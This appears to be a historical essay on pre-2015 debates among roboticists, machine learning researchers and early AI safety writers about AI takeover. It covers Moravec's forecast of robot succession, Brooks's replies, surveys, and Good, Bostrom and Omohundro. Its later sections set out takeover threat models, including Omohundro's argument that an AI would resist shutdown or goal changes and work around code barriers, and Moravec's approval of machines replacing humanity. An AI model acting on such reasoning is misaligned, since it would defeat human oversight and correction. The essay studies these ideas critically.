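# How roboticists and machine learning researchers differed on AI takeover risk before 2015

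## Who is being compared, and what they disagreed about

AI takeover is the idea that machines could gain lasting control over humanity's future, against people's will or without anyone's agreement. The early debate about it ran from 1988, when the roboticist Hans Moravec published *Mind Children*, to the first weeks of 2015, when people were publicly arguing over the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The main participants were people who built robots, people who built programs that learn from data, and a few writers who thought that capable AI would be dangerous unless its makers took great care.

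Some of the best-known dismissals of AI takeover risk came from roboticists, and their work may explain why. Someone who has spent years getting a machine to climb stairs may well conclude that intelligence depends on having a body that senses and acts in the world (the embodiment view), and that machines can't run anything until they can power, repair and build themselves. But Moravec was a roboticist and expected machines to replace people, while many machine learning researchers who had never worked with hardware were just as dismissive. Whether this explanation holds depends on who counts as a roboticist and on exactly what each person was dismissing.

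### Three groups, with people in common

Roboticists build machines that sense the physical world and act in it. Two branches of robotics come up often in this history. One is human-robot interaction (HRI), which *Live Document*, an online survey of the field by Goodrich and Schultz, defines as understanding, designing and evaluating robots for use by or with people. Those people may be next to the robot or, as with the Mars rovers, on another planet.

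The other branch is field robotics. *Field Robots* (Thorpe and Durrant-Whyte, 2001) describes the branch's machines as working in unstructured places: under water, in mines and forests, on farms and in the air. IEEE's *Field robots* traces the discipline to planetary rovers, driverless land vehicles and the automation of mining and farming in the late 1980s and 1990s, so the field was only just forming when *Mind Children* came out. Its practitioners had modest expectations of autonomy. *Session Overview Field Robotics* (Kelly and Thorpe, 2007) noted that most field robots were not fully autonomous, because the settings were complex and the tasks often dangerous, and that much of the effort went into sharing control between human and robot. This work may have made field roboticists skeptical of talk of robots taking over, but that is a guess, and testing it requires evidence from roboticists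 who gave their reasons.

Machine learning researchers write programs that get better at a task by learning from data, instead of spelling out the rules as programmers traditionally did. Much of their work before 2015, such as speech recognition, image classification and translation, did not require a robot. They are hard to isolate in the record because pollsters and professional bodies of the period mostly spoke of "AI researchers" or "computer scientists", which included specialists in logic, planning and many other areas.

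The early AI safety writers, who worked from about 2000 to 2014, argued that capable AI could do great harm even if nobody designed it to. They included Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI); Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford; and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Bailey (2007) reported in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* from a Singularity Institute conference in San Francisco, where about 600 people heard Yudkowsky describe an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid growth in ability as an AI improves the design of AI. Omohundro told them that self-improving machines would seek to preserve themselves and acquire resources. Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, doubted that progress in general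 was accelerating and pointed to a century of steady growth in world output.

The two groups attended the same conferences, and some people belonged to both. In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society in the United States, convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. The participants in AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* included Sebastian Thrun, who had led a driverless car team, Andrew Ng, who had taught helicopters to fly themselves, and Manuela Veloso and Peter Stone, who both worked on robot soccer. All four also did research on machine learning. Thrun co-edited the volume that contains Kelly and Thorpe's remarks with Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who would become the most quoted sceptic of 2014. Most tallies of opinion from this period include only about a dozen names, so counting Thrun as a roboticist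 or as a machine learning researcher could change the result.

### Four claims inside one question

The question "Is AI a threat?" involved at least four claims: that human-level AI, meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work, is possible; that it will come soon; that it would be dangerous by default; and that people should start working on the danger now. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the next without contradiction.

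In an invented example, a reporter asks two researchers whether AI will take over. Both laugh. Ruth, who builds orchard robots, thinks human-level AI is three centuries away, though it would frighten her if it came. Tomas, who trains speech recognisers, expects it within thirty years and thinks it will do as it is told. The reporter writes that experts dismiss AI risk, but Ruth and Tomas disagree about both when human-level AI will arrive and whether it would be dangerous. A sudden leap in what machines can do might alarm Ruth but not Tomas, who was expecting it. And if Ruth's estimate comes from her struggles with apple-picking hands, embodiment may explain her answer but not his.

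Real people differed in the same way, including on whether machines could ever match human intelligence. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College marking fifty years of AI, organisers asked the audience when machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that of the 123 people who answered, 50 chose "never" and another 50 chose "more than 50 years". Those who chose "never" had little reason to form a view on the danger.

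Timing caused more confusion. In January 2015, MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* answered Brooks and the philosopher John Searle, who had both criticized Bostrom, and much of it was devoted to separating the claims that had been confused. MIRI was a party to the dispute, but its evidence on this point was good. Searle had taken Bostrom to be warning that computers as intelligent as people would arrive soon. Bostrom had actually written that the experts in his survey put too little weight on late dates, and the most-cited authors among them gave even odds of human-level AI by 2050. Others at the 2007 conference expected it far sooner, including the entrepreneur Peter Voss, who thought it would take less than ten years. So being alarmed about AI did not reliably go with expecting it soon.

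A distant date also doesn't settle whether to start work. MIRI argued that the delay would be little comfort if human-level AI were 200 years away and a safe version 250. Brooks had cited a study of 95 forecasts, in which experts did no better than anyone else, and concluded that people should relax. Kaj Sotala, who co-wrote that study, replied that if nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive, nobody should be confident that it is far off. That seems right about the forecasts, but Brooks also had an engineering reason to expect a long wait. After more than a century of powered flight, researchers had only recently got an aircraft to land on a branch, and faster computers alone had not made that possible.

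"Dangerous" is also ambiguous, because it combines a prediction with a judgment about whether the outcome would be bad. Moravec predicted succession, in which machines replace humans as the leading form of intelligence, and he was largely content with it. His forecast was closer to Bostrom's than to Brooks's, but he disagreed strongly with Bostrom about whether anyone should try to prevent succession.

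No single label fits the AAAI panel well, because it mostly dismissed the risk but thought some of the relevant research was worth doing. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. Some panelists wanted to tell the public how unlikely such outcomes were. The panel also agreed that it would be valuable to study how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, to minimise surprises.

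The open letter that closes the period recommended research to make AI systems robust and beneficial. Its text, included in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), contains no forecast of human-level AI and doesn't mention machines taking control. The signatories included Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Omohundro; the machine learning researcher Yann LeCun; Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics; and Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision. A signature is decent evidence that the person wanted such research to begin, but very weak evidence of what they believed about takeover.

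### From *Mind Children* to the open letter

- 1988: Moravec publishes *Mind Children* and forecasts that machines will pass the computing power of the human brain in about forty years.
- 1999: In a second book, *Robot*, Moravec presents intelligent machines as humanity's evolutionary heirs.
- 2002: Gianmarco Veruggio coins the name "roboethics" for the ethics of designing, making and using robots.
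- September 2007: Yudkowsky, Omohundro and Norvig speak at the second Singularity Summit in San Francisco.
- February 2009: The AAAI panel meets at Asilomar, California; its chairs issue their interim report in August.
- 2012–2013: Vincent Müller and Bostrom survey four groups about human-level AI and its consequences.
- May 2014: Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek warn about advanced AI in *The Independent*.
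- July 2014: Oxford University Press publishes *Superintelligence*.
- November 2014: Brooks posts his reply to the alarm, "Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat".
- January 2015: MIRI responds to Brooks and Searle.
- 11 January 2015: The Future of Life Institute releases its open letter on AI research.

Almost nobody took Moravec's book seriously when it appeared, according to 虎嗅网's *汉斯·莫拉维克：AI预言成真，但人类可能无法控制神经网络* (2026), a Chinese article about a recent interview with him, even though Harvard University Press published it and *The New Yorker* reviewed it fairly well. The later entries are close together in time because opinion within AI was changing. Selman, in a set of slides titled *Intelligence Explosion*, recalled that in 2008–2009 the warnings came from outside the field and struck the panel as too alarmist. Five years later, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently,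 mainly, he said, because machine perception was finally starting to work. A remark from 2009 and one from late 2014 therefore can't simply be grouped together as "before 2015". Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, also named the panel as the root of that much longer project.

The Future of Life Institute's web page for the open letter is now dated 28 October 2015 and lists more than 11,000 signatures. But CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, is dated 11 January and gives the number of first signatories as just over seventy. The letter followed a conference that the Institute held in Puerto Rico on 2–4 January, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. On 15 January the entrepreneur Elon Musk announced $10 million for research along the letter's lines. Many of the later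 signatories joined after a great deal of publicity.

### What survives, and how it misleads

Interviews are the richest material, but they are mostly with famous people. Between 2010 and 2015, a project backed by the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society recorded more than a hundred oral histories to document how robotics became a science. The interviewees are described as "major figures in the field" in a description posted by Güner, in *Oral-History:Robotics History*. Veloso's interview, available in IEEE.tv's *Robotics History* (2015), is about her career, chiefly her work at Carnegie Mellon University. A roboticist who talks for an hour about her laboratory and never mentions takeover probably wasn't asked about it, so her silence doesn't mean she dismissed the risk.

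Journalists did ask researchers for their views, but they tended to seek out people with something startling to say. Moravec told *Wired* in 1995 that by 2040 robots would do every job at least as well as people, a forecast now in Elon University's collection of old predictions. Because his colleagues' opinions went unrecorded, the record overrepresents views like his.

Conference proceedings include less prominent researchers, but an engineer describing a mining vehicle has no reason to mention the fate of humanity, so silence there could mean scorn, indifference or a page limit. Popular books have the opposite bias, and someone who read only those would greatly overestimate how much roboticists discussed the subject. Geraci (2011), in *Martial bliss*, found that the supposedly inevitable passage to life after biology ran through the whole popular literature on robotics and AI, even where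 the subject was war. His earlier book, *Apocalyptic AI*, drew on interviews with roboticists and AI researchers, but its leading figures are Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

Films shaped many of the questions. The AAAI panel's first subgroup addressed lay people's fears, "as popularized in science fiction for decades", so part of what its members rejected came from films. In 2015, MIRI complained that both sides drew on fictional stereotypes. People who associated AI with dystopias cast researchers as mad scientists, and people who tested image software for a living cast Bostrom as a technophobe afraid of a robot uprising. The press was not solely responsible, since the anthropologist Richardson, who studied robot laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that fiction also influenced how the roboticists themselves worked.

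Surveys should correct for fame and leading questions, but there are very few. In one of the earliest, from 1972, the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. Of those who answered a question about an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines, about half called the risk negligible and most of the rest called it substantial.

Four decades later, Müller and Bostrom improved on this by separating danger from timing. They told respondents to assume that machines able to do most human jobs would exist at some point, and only then asked how good or bad the result would be. Their sample was weaker. They approached participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI and two conferences on general AI, members of a Greek AI association, and the hundred most-cited AI authors. Answers differed greatly between groups, with the average probability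 given to an existential catastrophe at 24% among the general AI participants and 8% among the most-cited authors. Response rates ranged from 10% to 65%. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased. When the surveyors pressed 28 other people who had not replied, three responded, far too few to show what the nonresponding majority thought.

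None of the four groups was a robotics body. Of the 170 respondents, 107 gave computer science as their home discipline and six gave another field of engineering. A roboticist could have chosen either, so the roboticists' answers can't be separated from the totals.

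## Roboticists who expected machines to replace humanity

Succession and hostile takeover can leave the same machines in charge. In a hostile takeover, machines seize control from people who would have stopped them if they could. In a succession, people may hand over the work willingly, merge with the machines, or live in comfort for a while and then die out. Even a gentle succession is an AI takeover if nobody agreed to it. In the best-known forecast of succession, by Hans Moravec, people consent at first but no longer do by the end.

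Moravec knew how hard robots were to build. He told Charles Platt, in the *Wired* profile *Superhumanism*, that he had spent most of the 1970s teaching a robot to cross a room. By 1979 it reached its destination three times out of four, taking five hours to travel 90 feet. He directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University from 1980. Yet in the prologue of *Mind Children*, quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec's*, he described a world in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". So years of struggling to make a robot work don't by themselves lead someone to dismiss the idea that machines will replace people.

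### How much computing a brain is worth

As a student at Stanford's AI laboratory, Moravec disagreed with its founder, John McCarthy, who held that existing computers lacked only the right programs to be fully intelligent. In the preface to *Robot*, posted online as *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (1998), Moravec recalled that computer vision had convinced him otherwise. One glimpse through a robot's camera produced about a million points, and the laboratory's computer took seconds to go through them once and hours to match the views from two eyes. Human vision did far more every tenth of a second.

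To measure the shortfall, he needed a piece of the nervous system that scientists understood well enough to compare with a program. He chose the retina. In *After Life* (1989), an article that he adapted from *Mind Children*, he made the calculation in four steps:

- The retina sends its results to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. Each fibre reports about ten times a second on one feature, such as a spot, line or movement, in its own patch of the image.
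- A computer vision program needs at least 100 instructions to produce one such result.
- Multiplying these figures gives one billion instructions a second, about the power of the Cray 2, then the fastest commercial supercomputer.
- The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina, but 100,000 times its volume. Moravec took 10,000 as a compromise, which gave 10 trillion instructions a second for the whole brain.

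A typical desk computer had about a millionth of the brain's power. The cost of computing had fallen a thousandfold every twenty years since the start of the century, so a millionfold improvement would take forty years. Personal computers would therefore match the brain's power in the late 2020s. Supercomputers needed only a 10,000-fold improvement, which would take a little over twenty years.

Moravec revised this estimate over three decades and traced the changes in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). He recalled that in the 1970s people in AI thought his figure horribly pessimistic, because they believed they already had enough computing power. For *Robot* he scaled up from the retina by volume alone, which raised the computing requirement tenfold.

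| Date of estimate | Instructions a second to match a brain | Machine he had in mind | When he expected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 1 trillion | A million linked microprocessors, for a few billion dollars | About ten years into a crash programme |
| 1988 | 10 trillion | A $10,000 personal computer | 2020 to 2030 |
| 1998 | 100 trillion | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 by his later account, or forty years by the book's preface |

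The extrapolation from retina to brain looks like the weakest step, but errors in it have a fairly small effect on the predicted date. If computing costs fall a thousandfold every twenty years, an estimate that is ten times too low delays the date by less than seven years. The date depends much more on whether people can write the software once the hardware is cheap.

In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), Moravec noted that AI researchers were stuck with computers running about one million instructions a second from 1960 to 1990, because their budgets shrank as fast as prices fell. By 1997 they had computers a hundred times as fast, and machines were reading text, recognising speech and driving across the country. This is good evidence that weak hardware had been holding the field back, but it doesn't show that hardware was the last obstacle.

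Moravec also pointed to chess. Machines reached world-champion level when their specialised chips had about a thirtieth of the computing power he estimated for a human brain. That fitted his estimate if the champion, Garry Kasparov, could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Moravec called this plausible, but he had no separate measurement of it.

### From reptile to heir

Moravec expected the missing software to come mainly from robotics. Programs that imitated conscious reasoning had no common sense, so a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle. Robot builders could instead follow the path of evolution, adding the abilities of simple animals first and those of complex animals later.

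In *The Universal Robot* (1991), Moravec gave each generation of robots a decade and explained the differences using a robot cooking beef Stroganoff. The first generation, from about 2000 to 2010, would have the brainpower of a reptile and follow fixed programs. If it banged its elbow on a cabinet while chopping, it would keep doing so until somebody moved it or changed its software. The second would have "pain" and "pleasure" signals that made it less likely to repeat a failed action, so it would gradually learn to chop with the other hand. The third, in the 2020s, would rehearse the recipe many times in a simulated kitchen before cooking it. Moravec thought such robots might be as smart as monkeys. For the fourth, in the 2030s, engineers would combine the simulator with reasoning programs from the rest of AI, giving the robot most human abilities.

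Moravec's view was close to the embodiment view. He thought that perceiving and moving were much harder for machines than reasoning, an observation now known as Moravec's paradox. He also thought the quickest way to build a mind was to start with a machine that had to see and move. He used the difficulty of doing this to estimate when it would happen, though other people might have found the difficulty reassuring.

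In a 1998 preface, Moravec admitted that *Mind Children* had been wrong about household robots. Several small companies were selling simple cleaning and security robots in 1988, and he had hoped that better ones would follow. But customers did not buy the early machines, and the companies failed. He guessed that his predicted dates were too early for the near term and too late for the long term.

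### Why Moravec welcomed it

Moravec thought that once robots could do every job better than people, they would run the companies and do the research. He expected people to live on a tax on automated businesses, paid out as a pension from birth. Platt asked what would stop robot-run companies from cheating. Moravec proposed built-in laws, a police force and antitrust rules. When Platt said the system still seemed unstable, Moravec agreed.

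Moravec expected people to lose control of robots in space. Companies would move production to the asteroids and put robots in charge of the factories. A small colony of robots could use local ore and sunlight to build whatever it needed, including copies of itself. If the parent company went out of business, its machines would be left unsupervised, without having had to seize the factories. They would compete, evolve and eventually want to use the Earth. Moravec told Platt that "the takeover will be swift and painless", and he put the probability of his projected future at 50 per cent or more.

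Moravec was content for machines to replace humanity, mainly because he thought they could inherit human culture. People pass on culture as well as DNA, and he argued that culture already held far more information and changed much faster. An intelligent robot, in his view, could carry that culture without needing human biology. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, his synopsis of *Robot*, he called such machines humanity's progeny and said that people should give them every advantage, then "bow out when we can no longer contribute". He distinguished "tame" machines, which people could induce to support them for a time, from "wild" ones beyond human control, and he thought the future belonged to the wild ones.

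Moravec thought individuals might also be able to join the machines. He imagined a robot surgeon replacing a conscious patient's brain one thin layer at a time with a computer simulation, while the patient pressed a button to compare each simulated layer with the original. He also thought that humanity in its present form would eventually meet a disaster it couldn't survive, such as a large meteor or an unstable sun. He saw no way to stop machines from replacing humanity, and compared people like himself to mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder.

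The argument from inheritance works only if the machines keep something that people value, and Moravec's own story gives a reason to doubt that they would. His tame robots learn their goals from people, but his wild ones descend from machines that have competed for matter and energy with no people around. Such competition would favour the resource-seeking that Omohundro predicted. Moravec replied to Platt that the machines would be interested in humans for the same reason that humans are interested in the origins of life, but that human interest has done very little to benefit bacteria.

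Consent is a problem too. When Platt asked about people who did not want any of this, Moravec answered that they would get used to it and that nobody would be forced to buy a housecleaning robot. He was right that buying one would be voluntary, but people who buy one have not thereby agreed to the end of the human species.

Some of Moravec's harshest early critics worked outside robotics. Platt reported that Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thought *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, and that the mathematician Roger Penrose had used the word "horrific" twice in an essay about Moravec's ideas.

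### The same forecast as a warning

Kevin Warwick was a professor of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, at the University of Reading in England. He built small robots and later experimented with electronic implants in his own arm. His *March of the Machines* (1997) warned that machines would become more intelligent than people and then dominate them, much as people dominate other animals. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) gives the book's original subtitle as *Why the New Race of Robots Will Rule the World*.

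Warwick came to think that people should keep up with machines by adding computers to their brains. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, contrasted this with Moravec's plan to leave the body behind. Warwick was a working engineer, but when the Royal Institution chose him to give its Christmas Lectures in 2000, some British AI researchers objected that he did not speak for their field.

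Hugo de Garis was further from mainstream robotics. He had trained in physics and worked mainly on "artificial brains", neural networks that he tried to evolve on programmable chips. In *The Artilect War* (2005) he predicted a war between "Cosmists", who want to build godlike machines called "artilects" (short for "artificial intellects"), and "Terrans", who want to prevent it. He thought the war could kill billions of people. These deaths would come from people fighting over whether to build the machines, so they could happen even if no machine ever took control. Yet Geraci lists de Garis among those who thought the arrival of such machines would be morally good, and notes his suggestion that the laws of physics might make it inevitable.

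The two men's views are limited evidence of what ordinary roboticists thought, but they show that people who worked on hardware could expect machines to become dominant and still disagree about what to do.

Bill Joy, chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the forecast to a much larger audience with his essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in *Wired* in April 2000. He worked in neither robotics nor machine learning. Joy took the prospect of human-level machines largely from Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, and he quoted *Robot* on what happens to a species when a superior competitor arrives. Moravec had compared the outcome to children outliving their parents, but Joy saw it as extinction. He grouped robots with engineered organisms and molecule-sized machines because all three might copy themselves, which could let a mistake spread. According to Bailey's summary,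 Joy concluded that such machines were too dangerous and that people should give up trying to create them.

Joy needed no new technical evidence for this, because he and Moravec mostly agreed about what was coming. They differed over whether humanity's replacement by its own inventions would be a loss.

Moravec was apparently unmoved. Geraci cites an article from the same year that quoted him supporting the change as morally good. Rodney Brooks, who led robotics research at MIT, had a different answer to fears like Joy's. In *Flesh and Machines* (2002), as quoted on the Stanford web page *Fast, Cheap, and Out of Control*, he wrote that there was no need to worry about "mere robots taking over from us", because people would soon be able to redesign their own bodies and would match the abilities of any robot. His argument doesn't depend on machines being stupid or helpless.

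Other roboticists were less calm. Benjamin Kuipers, who worked on AI and robotics at the University of Michigan, wrote in an undated essay, *What about the Singularity?*, that on some days the technologies he worked with scared the daylights out of him. He worried about speed because electronics runs six to eight orders of magnitude faster than the brain. He imagined his laboratory building a human-level AI around noon one Friday and leaving to celebrate without shutting down the computers. At a million times human speed, the machine would have more than seven thousand years to think before Monday morning, even without a body.

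### Brooks in 2007

Brooks returned to the subject in his keynote at the 2007 Singularity Summit, "The Singularity: A Period Not An Event". *New Conferences on IT Conversations* (2007) announced the audio that November, and the fullest written version is a partial transcript by a blogger, goatchurch (2007), in *The Panasonic Professor*. According to the transcript, Brooks said that the world would change before machines with general intelligence arrived, and pointed out that he had said "when", not "if". He added that "we will be long gone, but in a positive way". *Liveblogging the Singularity Summit 2007* (2007), a set of notes an audience member posted that day, also records that Brooks believed such machines were coming.

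Brooks objected to how people imagined the arrival of general intelligence in machines. Hollywood, he said, takes today's world and adds one thing, such as a superintelligent robot. *Impressions from the Singularity Summit 2007* (Corwin, 2007) recounts his comparison to the Parisians who watched the first hot-air balloons in 1783 and could not have asked useful questions about aircraft noise. Brooks described several ways general intelligence might emerge, including from robots that look after people at home and from brain implants developed from today's cochlear implants. He expected many people to have implants themselves by then. An Associated Press report, reposted in *I think I saw this movie* (2007), quoted him as saying that "who is us and who is them" would become a different sort of question.

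Brooks even used an extrapolation like Moravec's, starting from Moravec's own robot cart. According to Lamis (2007), in *[Exclusive] Rodney Brooks Keynote at Singularity Summit*, he showed the cart, which had travelled 20 metres in six hours in the late 1970s, and then a Stanford car that had driven an entire desert race in about the same time in 2005. He concluded that the distance a robot could travel on its own had doubled every two years.

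Brooks also doubted that anyone would build a general intelligence by accident, which he thought was about as likely as accidentally building a 747 in the back yard. He wondered whether humans were clever enough to build a general intelligence even on purpose. The accounts differ on one of his jokes. In Corwin's version, an AI comes to see people as chipmunks. In the liveblog, someone near the star Tau Ceti is laughing at humans for being chipmunks, not quite smart enough to build an AI. The first version is about danger and the second is about whether building an AI is possible at all, so the wording of any single account is weak evidence of what he said.

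Brooks did want governments to act on a nearer danger, military robots. About 5,000 were then in use in Iraq and Afghanistan, including some made by iRobot, the company he had co-founded. He said it was time to consider adding rules to the Geneva Conventions on whether robots could choose their own targets. When someone asked whether developing AI for the American military could lead to a nightmare, he replied that scientists had faced such questions since Leonardo da Vinci and that this one was not specific to AI.

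Ten years before the summit, in Errol Morris's documentary *Fast, Cheap and Out of Control*, Brooks had suggested that humans might not be necessary in a world of intelligent machines. Afflictor's blog post *Rodney Brooks* reports that he later disowned the remark, saying he had made it during a long day of filming. His position in 2007 was more careful, but it depended on people and machines improving together, so that the distinction between them may blur before anyone can take over. If software improves much faster than surgeons can fit implants, as Kuipers's example suggests it might, most people will still be fully human.

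### Moravec among his colleagues

The religion scholar Robert Geraci, who wrote *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), spent a summer at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute. Moravec had retired from the university by then, and replied to Geraci's email that he was too busy "making it happen" to talk. A colleague of Moravec's told Geraci to go to Moravec's workplace at 11 p.m., because Moravec worked all the time and would talk at length once he started. Geraci thought that would be rude and didn't go. He told the story in a 2026 episode of the podcast *Hunger for Wholeness*, "Apocalyptic AI and the Stories Technology Tells with Robert Geraci."

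The colleague sounds fond of Moravec, but the remark doesn't show whether he believed any of Moravec's forecasts. In 1995, Platt found that Moravec was widely respected as a pioneer of robotics, and wondered where his careful research ended and his speculation began. Engineers could use Moravec's methods for mapping a room without accepting his views on the fate of humanity.

Geraci argued that Moravec and Kurzweil took the structure of their story from Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing. In both, people suffer in limited bodies, history is heading towards an imminent transformation, and the faithful receive new bodies in a perfected world where even the dead return. Moravec, who was raised Catholic but rebelled as a teenager, gave this argument some support when he told Platt that his ideas about resurrection were in some ways not so different from those of early theologians.

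Geraci accepted that a forecast can resemble scripture and still be right, and said that the promises mattered to public debate whether or not they were plausible. Moravec's repeated changes of date don't distinguish his forecasts from religious prophecy, since religious movements also postpone the end of the world when it fails to arrive. But he published the arithmetic behind his dates, so critics can dispute them on technical grounds, for example by challenging his estimate of how much computing it takes to match a retina.

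The religious reading also does not easily explain why people in the same culture disagreed. Geraci compared American writers with Japanese ones, including the roboticist Masahiro Mori, who wrote that robots had the potential for buddhahood. He concluded that religious surroundings affect how a society receives robots. That may be so, but Brooks and Moravec both worked in the United States, and Brooks saw no value in leaving the body behind. The scholar Syed Mustafa Ali objected that Geraci had neglected the history and politics of race and colonialism. Geraci and Robinson praised this criticism and published it alongside their own introduction.

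## The early AI safety argument, and what it says about bodies

Moravec expected intelligence to grow out of robotics, but the early AI safety writers were much less interested in robots. Their argument is about a program that is very good at making plans, and it hardly matters what the program runs on. Several people supplied the argument's five premises between 1965 and 2014.

| Premise | What the machine needs for it to hold |
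|---|---|
| Machines that match people at designing machines will go on to design much better ones | Skill at engineering and programming |
| A highly intelligent machine could have almost any final goal | A way of ranking outcomes |
| Almost any final goal gives a machine reasons to survive and gather resources | The ability to foresee the results of its actions |
| People will struggle to specify a goal that covers everything they care about | Nothing, since the mistake is a human one |
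| A machine that plans well enough can gain power over the physical world | Some contact with people or other machines |

None of these premises requires malice, consciousness or a robot body. The last premise comes closest to requiring a body, because a program that couldn't affect anything outside its own computer couldn't take over.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The first premise comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken German codes with Alan Turing. In a 1965 paper, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long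 as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book on the dangers of AI, Barrat writes that people who quote the passage often leave out that condition.

Good also expected the step beyond human ability to be cheap. He wrote that building a machine with only ordinary intellect would be a waste of money, but that if anyone could do it, a machine at double the cost could probably be ultraintelligent.

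Good's interest grew out of early machine learning. In 1960 IBM asked him to evaluate the Perceptron, a neural network that learned to recognise simple patterns, and in 1962 he gave the first talks on which he based the paper. A chapter he wrote that year mentions robots, but only as a cause of unemployment. He called them "low-grade robots that the main machines had designed". The intelligent machines come first and design the robots, which reverses Moravec's order.

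Good began his 1965 paper by declaring that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In 1998, when he was 82, he wrote in biographical notes for an award ceremony that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. Nobody read the notes aloud at the ceremony, and Barrat learned of them from Good's former assistant after Good had died.

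### Why intelligence doesn't settle the goal

An ultraintelligent machine would be harmless if intelligence brought good intentions with it. Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft chapter for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, argued that people are bad at judging whether it does, because they predict other minds by consulting their own. This works on other humans, who share the same basic emotions, but people also do it where it doesn't work. He cited an experiment by the psychologists Barrett and Keil, who told people stories about a superintelligent computer with sensors covering every square centimetre of the Earth. The subjects still pictured it in strongly human terms.

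By this reasoning, fearing that robots will resent their masters is the same mistake as trusting robots to be grateful. Yudkowsky thought that two AI designs might differ more from each other than a person does from a petunia. He thought disaster was most likely to come from a team that didn't really understand its own program but felt sure it would be friendly.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) turned the point about goals into his orthogonality thesis, the claim that how intelligent a machine is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to reach an end. A machine could be very skilled in this sense and use that skill only to count the grains of sand on a Philippine island. He thought such a machine would be easier to build than one with human values, which are much more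 complicated.

One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what is morally right and then do it. Bostrom gave two replies. If the philosopher David Hume was right that beliefs can't move anyone to act without some desire, then knowing what is right wouldn't be enough. Even if Hume was wrong, a machine might be superb at planning but lack the ability to grasp moral truths. These replies show that an intelligent machine with a terrible or pointless goal is possible. They don't show how likely anyone is to build one, and Bostrom didn't present the thesis as a forecast.

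### Instrumental drives

The psychologist Steven Pinker accepted that intelligence and goals are separate, and found this reassuring. He wrote on the website Edge in 2014 that "being smart is not the same as wanting something", and that the urge to dominate came from natural selection in certain primates. Drawing on work Omohundro had done several years earlier, MIRI replied that final goals might vary freely but subgoals would not, because some things are useful for almost any purpose.

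Omohundro presented the idea in March 2008 at a conference in Memphis. Ron Arkin, a roboticist, had finished a talk on the ethics of military robots by suggesting that some of the audience might wish he were discussing chess machines. According to the transcript, published by Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, he told them that even a chess robot could be dangerous. He gave it the single goal of playing chess well and worked out what else would follow if it were powerful enough:

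- An improvement to its algorithms would help in every later game, so the robot has reason to rewrite itself. If its makers block access to its code, the barrier becomes one more problem to solve.
- Inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles for ever. To avoid such losses, the robot has reason to act as if it were maximising expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is.
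- If someone changes its goal to playing checkers, it will play less chess, so it has reason to prevent the change.
- If someone switches it off, it will play no chess at all, so it has reason to prevent that too.
- More computers, energy and matter would help it play better, and nothing in its goal counts the harm to whoever has them now.

The robot might instead cheat. If its goal were to maximise an internal count of games won, it could increase the count without playing. Omohundro agreed that this could happen, but said it depended on how the programmers wrote the goal. A goal about real games of chess wouldn't have the flaw.

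Omohundro called these tendencies "drives". *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the paper behind the talk, def
ines them as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so he thought careful designers could prevent the harm. But he also told the Memphis audience that the machine would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess", which made it easy to hear his argument as a warning about wicked robots. His talk came closest to describing real malice in an exception suggested by Carl Shulman, who later worked with Bostrom. In a conflict, a machine might deliberately give itself a desire for revenge and reveal it to its opponents to deter them.

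Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People don't usually have a drive to file their tax returns, he wrote, but most have good reasons to. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, also rejected the word and wrote about unintended instrumental actions instead.

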